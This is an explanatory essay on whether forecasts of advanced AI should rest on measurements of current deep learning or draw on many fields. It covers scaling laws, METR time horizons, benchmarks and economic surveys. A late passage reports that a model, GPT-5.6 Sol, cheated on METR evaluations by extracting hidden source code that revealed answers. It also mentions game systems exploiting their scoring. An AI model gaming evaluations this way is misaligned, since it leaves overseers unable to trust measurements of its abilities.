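# Should forecasts of advanced AI draw on many fields or on current deep learning?

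## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasters of advanced AI try to estimate when machines will be able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, how developers will get there, and what will follow. Such forecasts go back at least to 1973, when Donald Michie surveyed an audience after a lecture, and researchers ran twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). Forecasters disagree about the dates and also about which facts bear on them. Some work almost entirely from measurements of present AI systems. Others add neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics or the history of technology, and some doubt that present methods will succeed.

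Take one question: will AI do most office work by 2035?

A deep learning researcher would probably start by measuring how well current models perform. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of work tasks and tested 41 language models on examples of them. People with experience of each job rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the outputs passed. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' pass rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, pass rates will reach 88 to 97% on most tasks by 2030. Failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years on these estimates, so extending the trend to 2035 would leave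 failure rates of a few per cent. However, the sample includes only tasks on which a language model would save at least a tenth of the worker's time, according to estimates generated by an older model, GPT-4. It therefore excludes work for which such models looked useless from the start. Mertens and colleagues also treat their projection as an upper bound, since growth in computing power or improvement in algorithms may slow.

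A neuroscientist might start from the brain, because it is the one system that already does office work. One approach is to estimate how much computation a brain performs and when machines will be able to perform as much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that it is an assumption that machines matching it would also match human ability. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and researchers checked it. Another neuroscientist might instead ask which of the brain's faculties present machines lack.

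An economic historian would look at how long earlier inventions took to change workplaces. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity across US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months suggest. Even so, the historian could accept all of the deep learning researcher's measurements and still answer no for 2035.

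So far these three people have not contradicted one another. "Do most office work" can mean that machines could do the work or that they are doing it in most offices, and the historian has answered a different question from the other two.

### Deep learning, the current paradigm and advanced AI

Deep learning means training large neural networks on data. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern language model has billions of them. Training software gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces skills that no programmer wrote in by hand.

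The current paradigm is one approach within deep learning. Developers pre-train a large network on a broad mass of text and other data, then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. They then give it time to reason before it answers, and tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. A new kind of neural network trained quite differently would still be deep learning, but it would fall outside the current paradigm. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating the claim that deep learning will produce advanced AI as the same as the claim that the current approach will.

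Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many sources prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which Sarma and colleagues list several competing definitions. Some are based on performance at paid work, others on the range of a system's mental abilities or its capacity to pursue goals unaided. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests.

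Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about machines that outperform people at every task, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two phrasings to mean nearly the same thing. This is a good reason to check what each forecaster meant before comparing dates from different forecasts.

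### Four different questions

The forecast that gets the most attention is when a capability will arrive, meaning when some system can first do a given task, even if only inside the company that built it. Mertens and colleagues address this for written work.

A second kind of forecast concerns which technical method will lead to advanced AI, and how quickly systems will improve before and after that point. Speed also has rival definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond human level, and calls the transition fast if it takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades or more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines speed by economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring unprecedented economic growth.

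Forecasts of behaviour concern whether capable systems will pursue aims of their own, and whether they will stay within their instructions when nobody is checking. Capability curves are poor evidence for these forecasts. If an experienced paralegal rates a system's memo 7, we learn that the memo was usable, but almost nothing about what the same system would do with access to the firm's bank account. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might count as AGI by an economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

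Economic forecasts concern jobs, wages and growth. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* presents forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. The forecasters start from a workplace in which 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. They expect employment to fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the occupations most exposed to AI and to grow by 4.6% in the least exposed. The 17.2% fall need not conflict with a projected AI success rate of 88 to 97% on written tasks, because a firm can use AI to draft acceptable reports and still keep most of the people who used to draft them.

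Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to measure how much of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve and how much is about its effect on the economy. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public to predict the US economy, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance on average, yet the median respondent in every group expected growth of only about 2.5% a year. Among the experts, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less came from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

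If that is right, better measurements of language models would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved. But the scenarios fix capabilities only up to 2030, while the long-run outcomes extend to 2050. If two experts expect different technology in the 2030s and 2040s, this analysis would classify their disagreement as economic.

An evidence base, the set of systems and fields whose observed behaviour a forecast rests on, can therefore be strong for one question and nearly worthless for another. The history of electrification shows how slowly factories reorganise, but it would not have helped predict when somebody would invent the dynamo. Test scores on office tasks help predict when AI will gain a capability, but estimating the effect on jobs also requires a separate theory of adoption.

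### From evidence to prediction

A common way to forecast from evidence is trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured curve into the future. A parent does this when guessing a child's height next year from the birthday marks on a door frame. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which did badly, and suggest that having a precise target with an accepted scale helped. Forecasters now extrapolate scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used in training, and time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete.

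Past data do not determine which curve a forecaster should fit to them. A record of a child's height, for example, does not show when growth will stop, so extending the trend can predict too much growth. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and predict that growth will level off too soon. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens, to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States, it is now about 92% and still rising.

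An anchor is a known system or quantity from which an estimate starts. Someone selling a house, for example, might start with what the house next door sold for and adjust for an extra bedroom. Some AI forecasts use the brain's computing power as an anchor, although there is no agreed figure for it.

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. The psychologist Kahneman gives the standard illustration in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, each member wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest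 had taken less than seven years. The expert's own guess, made a few minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the book took eight more years.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of thinking the inside view, because it reasons from the particulars of the case, such as the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those particulars aside and looks at what happened in similar cases. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's figures in his own anecdote a fluke, and argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the class of similar cases well.

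The main difficulty in forecasting advanced AI from base rates is that there are no earlier cases. A forecaster can use general-purpose technologies, ambitious research programmes or previous predictions about AI as the reference class, but each gives a different base rate. Reasoning from mechanism, the more respectable form of the inside view, can be used for something that has never happened before. Engineers in 1969 had no record of earlier crewed Moon landings, so they relied on mechanics. But the mechanism must be right, and nobody yet has a theory of intelligence that compares with Newton's theory of motion.

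A forecaster is using analogy when the cases are few or the resemblance is loose. Expecting a new flatmate to be untidy because the last one was is an analogy, whereas a letting agent's records on 500 tenants would be a reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people use the good reputation of reference classes to support much weaker arguments. His list of things he had heard people call "the outside view" included trend extrapolation, surveys of experts, and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. A well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared both on that list and on his list of things people call "the inside view".

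The inside and outside views do not correspond to the two sides of the dispute over evidence. Deep learning researchers can take the outside view by extending a line of test scores, which requires no account of why the scores rise. A neuroscientist who explains what memory contributes to planning is taking the inside view, because that explanation involves detailed reasoning about mechanism.

### Choosing the evidence and choosing the system

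People also tend to merge two decisions that are separate: which fields supply the evidence, and which kind of AI the forecast is about.

Forecasts about deep learning often use evidence from outside computer science. Cotra's model uses the brain's computation as an anchor to estimate when developers could train a sufficiently capable neural network. Psychology can also inform these forecasts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a leading theory of human cognition, which divides general intelligence into ten domains, and adapted the matching tests for machines. Sarma and colleagues report that two deep learning systems, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57% respectively, with severe weakness in long-term memory.

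Evidence about current systems can also lead to the conclusion that developers need something else. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues from the behaviour and design of language models that they cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. The replacement he proposes is still deep learning, but the neural network would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text.

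Both decisions can also point away from present systems. Kokotajlo's examples include a forecaster whose background in computational neuroscience suggests that researchers are a decade from replicating the brain's core principles. For Mertens and colleagues, both decisions point towards present systems. Someone who objects to a forecast should say which decision is wrong. Showing that brain estimates are unreliable does not show that language models will suffice, and a forecaster can believe that language models will suffice while thinking that test scores are a bad guide to when they will.

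Three broad views recur. The first is that measurements of current deep learning are the best evidence, and that distant fields mostly add noise. The second is that a forecast needs several fields, because measuring today's models can only partly answer questions about adoption, behaviour and limits. The third is that advanced AI may be built using a different technical approach, which forecasts based on current systems could miss.

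Few people hold any of these views in its strict form. Sarma and colleagues sort opinion by expected outcome into three groups: those who think more computing power will suffice, those who expect to need a new method, and those who doubt that the economy will change quickly. They call these ideal types that individual experts often combine. Fisher and Severini think the dispute depends more on philosophies of history than on technical facts, and they divide both believers and sceptics into strong and weak camps. Their diagnosis fits century-long arguments about accelerating progress better than it fits a projection to 2030 from rated office tasks. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel which methods the field should use, the panel favoured a wide variety, with statistical methods looking most promising and expert judgement a useful supplement. Only 15 of the 32 people invited took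 part, and the organisers had mostly sought experience in economics or forecasting, so some preference for variety was likely from the start. Mertens and colleagues, whose forecast is about as close to pure measurement as any, still go beyond their own data when they explain why their curve might bend, citing doubts about the future supply of computing power.

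## The case for forecasting from current deep learning

Mertens and colleagues could make a definite projection about office work in 2030 because the systems they studied already exist. People who forecast mainly from current deep learning have the same advantage. Developers usually build a new model by keeping most of its predecessor's design and training methods and adding data, computing power and refinements. A researcher can run the predecessor on hundreds of tasks, change one ingredient and run it again, which nobody can do with the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain. When a forecast from a measured trend is wrong, the forecaster also tends to find out soon.

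A forecast based on current deep learning can be corrected within months, while a forecaster who relied on the history of electrification might wait decades for a comparable correction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model then managed tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) was calling her software forecasts much too conservative.

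### Planning around known methods

Paul Christiano set out an early version of the case in 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with the kinds of learning methods they already had and much more computing power. He put the chance of this at more than 10%.

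Christiano asked what alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, should work on. They can write code and run experiments today only for methods that are already known. If advanced AI needs new ideas, it will probably still use many present techniques, so some of the work will carry over. If advanced AI arrives soon, developers will have had little time to replace their current methods, and preparation is also most urgent in that case.

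These reasons justify preparing for a scenario even if it has only a 10% chance of happening, so they don't show that it is likely. But the point about timing does apply to forecasts, because the nearer the date, the less time anyone has to invent an unknown method, scale it up and put it to use. Current systems are therefore a very good guide for a forecast about 2028, but Christiano's argument gives much less reason to ignore everything else in a forecast about 2050.

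Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that machine learning behaves unlike the fields people compare it to. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and often compares making it safe to computer security or rocket engineering. Pope pointed out that swapping neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would destroy the rocket. Researchers can train copies of one model on different tasks, then add together the changes in their parameters to get a model that is good at several of the tasks. They can also double the size of a network without redesigning the rest of the training process, and larger networks often learn faster.

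Pope also gave a historical example. Classical statistical theory implied that a network with far more parameters than it needed would memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Large networks did well on new examples anyway, and theorists later revised their assumptions. In that case, people who trained networks and looked at the results made better forecasts than theorists in a respected neighbouring field.

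Pope's examples are strong evidence against forecasts that rest on a comparison with rockets, but they are irrelevant to whether economists can predict how many chips the industry will buy. Pope also accepts some evidence from outside deep learning. He thinks the way people acquire their values can teach us something about AI, although he rejects the usual arguments from evolution.

### Scaling laws

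The best evidence that deep learning is predictable comes from scaling laws. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next piece of text, and its error measures how badly it guesses on average. Some of this error will always remain, because no model could know which name a novelist is about to give a character. The rest is the reducible error, L, which falls as the computing power used in training, C, increases:

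L = aC^(-b)

Here a sets the overall level of error and b sets how quickly the error falls. The formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so the trend is easy to extend.

If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the error would take 2^20 times the computing power, roughly a millionfold increase. Steady progress along the line therefore requires developers to keep multiplying their computing power. Whether they can depends on money, chips and electricity, which the formula doesn't cover.

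In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a formula of this kind, with an added constant for the irreducible error, to smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the formula to predict the model's final error on computer code that was not in its training data, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI published this prediction only after learning the result, so outsiders cannot tell how many similar predictions failed. But Sarma and colleagues, who find serious faults in most AI forecasting methods, still count the regularity of scaling laws as a real predictive signal.

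Even an accurate prediction of a model's error leaves much uncertain about what the model will be able to do. The error is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a skill that matters in only a tiny share of that text, such as checking a proof, can improve sharply while the average hardly moves. Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps, so gradual improvement on each step produces a steep rise in success on the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 82% of the time.

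According to the same OpenAI report, the company could predict GPT-4's pass rate on some programming problems from the results of smaller models. On another test, models had to judge whether a gamble had been sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

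### Measuring ability in human working time

Since error is a poor guide to ability, some forecasters track ability directly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single capabilities index and tracks it across models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time.

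In January METR (2026) released a new version of its measurements, based on 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock, or estimates the time where it has no usable human attempt. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long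 they take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would be 31.3 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. When a model will reach it depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR's figures yield three estimates, depending on how far back the fitted trend begins.

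| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by 17 months. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon matters less. METR's confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the forecast that assumes an 89-day doubling time would shift only to May 2027 if it started from the low end, or October 2026 if it started from the high end.

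A long window includes more data, but some of it comes from models such as GPT-2 that have little in common with present systems. The window from 2024 covers the period in which developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and gave models time to reason. If those changes permanently raised the pace, 89 days is the better guide. But the boost may be temporary, because developers started out spending very little on reinforcement learning and cannot keep raising its share of the budget at the same rate. The fitted lines do not show what caused the acceleration, so a forecaster has to judge the cause to choose between the windows.

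The forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. METR uses an exponential, meaning a constant doubling time, because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no slowdown that would justify an S-curve, and tiny differences in the early data would greatly change the height of an S-curve's ceiling. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, though they give only weak reason to believe that there is none.

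Two months after the January figures, METR (2026) explained a mistake in its fitting method. An unnecessary term had made all the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Fixing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If the doubling time stayed the same, a 20% cut to the starting point would delay the 167-hour forecast by only about one month with a doubling time of 89 days, or two months with one of 196 days.

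Other choices affect the estimate more. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing its occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

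A harder problem for the extrapolation is that METR's tasks are too short. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and in the January version METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The 167-hour target is about ten times that limit, so if a model reaches the target in February 2027, METR will need a new set of tasks to confirm it.

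Uncertainty in the measurements weakens the claim that forecasters can check their trends within months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the 89-day trend predicted a horizon of about nine and a half hours, and the 196-day trend predicted about seven. The measured horizon was 12 hours, above both predictions, but the 95% confidence interval that Cotra quotes runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with either trend. Cotra does not take the exact number literally, and her quick revision is not a clean test of the faster trend. METR's staff have become more explicit about the difficulty of measurement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

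### Test tasks and real work

METR's tests would differ from ordinary work even if the tasks were longer. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are slower than an employee who already knows the project. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

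*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares such measurements with data from inside AI companies. It reports that on real research work, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three to four times as long as the company figures.

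Forecast dates depend heavily on whether this gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap would delay them by five doublings, or about 15 months at 89 days per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the length of the real tasks that models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast. But four months at one company is a short record. Staff also choose which tasks to give the models, and if they assign harder work as the models improve, measured progress will be slower than actual progress.

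As a remedy, Naam proposes collecting more data on how current systems perform in real use. His criticism is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks, but he too prefers measuring current deep learning to reasoning from more distant cases.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve and developers try to score well on them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one software setup and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral setup.

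Some models now cheat on evaluations as well. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so a forecast extrapolated from such results depends partly on that choice too.

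### When the trend changes

Extrapolating a past trend means assuming that its causes will keep working in the same way. AI systems now help develop their successors, which could make that assumption false.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, concluded that by October the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, also with much uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

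If a change of this size had affected progress on METR's tasks from the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the doubling time would have halved from 196 days to 98, and the forecast in the worked example would have moved from July 2028 to March 2027.

The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR acknowledges that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these explanations because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

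Supporters of forecasting from current systems can reply that METR detected the change within about a year by measuring those systems. No study of electrification would have found it. Such measurements help forecasters recognise a break that has already begun, but predicting how far the acceleration will go requires a model of how research output responds when part of the labour becomes very cheap. A graph of time horizons does not provide that model, whereas economists have long studied the question in other industries.

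### Are deep learning researchers overconfident?

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more sociological objection. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* they argued that the field's central belief is that researchers can solve any new learning problem by collecting enough examples, and that this belief leads them to neglect the differences between problems. Recognising objects in a photograph is very different from predicting who will commit a crime, and deep learning had done poorly at predictions about people's lives.

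Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field's history had made this worse. Neural network researchers had spent decades proving sceptics wrong, so they tended to dismiss doctors or social workers who told them a task was harder than it looked. Many had also worked on advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, and had become used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark. Good benchmark results are not enough for hospitals or self-driving cars.

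Later progress counts against part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor listed language tasks among the narrow areas where general learning methods had beaten specialist knowledge, and doubted that these methods would do the same in messier work. Language models then took the methods much further than the essay would have led most readers to expect. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, to roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6, less than three years later. Anyone who ignored such extrapolations because of the essay would have made bad predictions about software.

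Their warning about the gap between the laboratory and the workplace has held up much better. It fits METR's findings on messy tasks and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google. Rising scores on programming tasks don't count against their claim about predicting crime or job performance, because those tasks test something else. Explaining why a group tends to be overconfident cannot settle whether a particular forecast is wrong. To judge that, one has to look at how the forecaster got the number.

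Some forecasters have in effect followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about expertise. Mertens and colleagues, for example, used raters who knew each job and found that pass rates still rose.

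## The case for drawing on many fields

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used to side mostly with people who forecast by measuring current systems. In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts from 2022, he explained that he had changed his mind because he had come to expect larger systems to differ in kind from smaller ones, in ways that a curve fitted to the smaller ones would miss. He still gave measurements more weight than any other evidence.

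Steinhardt took his title from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when there is enough of it. AI has had several such changes. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, once computers could store and process the nearly three million sentences it learned from. Later, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it to do that.

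Longer training can have the same effect on a network that stays the same size. In 2021 Power and colleagues trained small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network answered every training example correctly but got almost every new problem wrong, so it had apparently only memorised the answers. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 steps would have predicted no improvement on new problems, but after about 100,000 steps accuracy on them suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

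Steinhardt listed four breaks of this kind, around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021. He argued that pure extrapolation undermines itself, because the increasing frequency of breaks is itself a trend. He admitted that he had probably favoured recent and striking cases, and four hand-picked events are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent. Some apparent breaks result from how a task is scored, as with the 20-step task on which steady gains look like a leap. But GPT-3's new ability points to a limit that better scoring would not remove. Forecasters can extend a curve only if someone is already measuring the right thing, and before 2020 few people had thought to measure how well a language model learns from its instructions.

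### Steinhardt's three anchors

If trends break, a forecaster needs other things to compare future AI with. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt calls these "anchors". He uses the word for whole classes of comparable things, so an anchor is closer to a reference class than to a single example.

Current machine learning is the obvious anchor for forecasts. Steinhardt considers it a good starting point, but one that misses whatever appears only at larger scale. Forecasters can also use humans as an anchor, by listing what humans do well and current systems do badly, then expecting later systems to acquire those skills. This method doesn't predict when they will, and Steinhardt worries that comparisons with humans are more persuasive than their mixed record justifies. He added in reply to a reader that humanity is also only one example.

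Steinhardt's third anchor is thought experiments, especially the question of what a perfect optimiser would do. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. The exercise can suggest dangers that no existing system shows and that nobody would find by imagining a very clever human. But it leaves out almost everything researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and change gradually during training. Steinhardt thinks this makes people who rely on it too pessimistic. He also finds thought experiments unreliable on details. Early ones imagined a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

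One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked for a case where philosophers had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he was claiming only that the two approaches have different strengths. He thought most machine learning researchers gave about 95% of the weight to empirical evidence, while he gave it 70%.

The objection is fair, and later events only partly resolve it. People who thought about perfect optimisers did expect AI systems to pursue a high score rather than the intended task, and METR later caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting a hidden answer. But small game-playing systems were exploiting flaws in their scoring years before Steinhardt wrote, so a researcher who looked only at existing systems would have had the same warning.

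Steinhardt also conceded a lot to those who favour measuring current systems. He thinks findings about these systems generalise surprisingly far, even across sudden changes. For example, researchers discovered in 2013 that they could make a network misclassify a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Networks then changed a great deal, first through pre-training and later through learning from examples in the prompt. In 2022 Steinhardt still knew of no network that was immune to this, and the same partial remedy worked on all of them.

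He found a longer record in biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a small group of biologists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, though some colleagues thought these viruses too simple to teach them much. Many of their findings also held for humans, who have some 30 trillion cells. A reader responded by imagining an alien that studies a gut bacterium to learn about Earth's intelligent beings and concludes that they reproduce by splitting in two.

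Both stories can be right, because some findings carry over and others don't. Steinhardt argues that a finding generalises when some mechanism makes it do so, and that people often recognise the mechanism only afterwards. A forecaster who works from current systems therefore has to judge which of today's patterns have causes that will persist, and scaling experiments alone may not reveal those causes.

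### Inferences from other fields

Neuroscientists have estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need, and biologists have offered a comparison with human evolution. Other inferences concern AI's motives, inner workings and effect on society, and each depends on an assumption about how closely AI resembles what the source field normally studies.

Cognitive science bears on whether a capable AI would share human motives. One reader of Steinhardt's post, debating this with another, argued that evolution builds most of our motives, while we learn most of our intelligence during our lives. For example, people seek revenge even when it ruins their other plans, which suggests that the drive is built in rather than calculated. Social drives also vary greatly between people, and those with very different drives, including sociopaths and people with autism, can be highly competent. He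 inferred that an AI could be very capable but have no sense of fairness unless its designers worked out how to provide one.

That inference assumes that the genome specifies social drives in some detail. The other reader thought that people are born with far fewer of these drives and learn nearly all their values. On that view, an AI that learns from human culture would have values within the human range. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, so a forecaster of AI behaviour who ignores psychology still has to take a position on it.

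Complex systems research covers things with many interacting parts, such as brains, economies and ecosystems. Steinhardt thinks forecasters neglect it, and he borrowed his central idea, emergence, from it. A more exact example comes from PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems into AI safety. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai, then affiliated with the programme, and colleagues tested a prediction using computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to describe what an observer must keep track of to predict a process.

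Shai and colleagues generated strings of symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a running probability for each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point inside a triangle. A theory from outside machine learning gives the exact pattern of points that the predictor would visit, which is a fractal. The team then trained a small network, of the design that language models use, to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity. The theory had correctly predicted a precise feature of a neural network. Applying it to advanced AI requires assuming that ordinary text resembles these artificial processes closely enough, and nobody can write down the hidden states of ordinary text.

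Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, drew up a broader agenda in 2019, with 30 questions that he thought would probably need expertise from outside AI. Seven were about forecasting. He asked how animals' mental abilities grow with brain size and learning time, how the supply of chips would respond to demand, and how AI resembles electricity or nuclear weapons. He also asked whether economists could restate the fear of losing control of AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose interests differ. These questions show where other fields might help, but forecasters would need answers to them before they could improve their forecasts.

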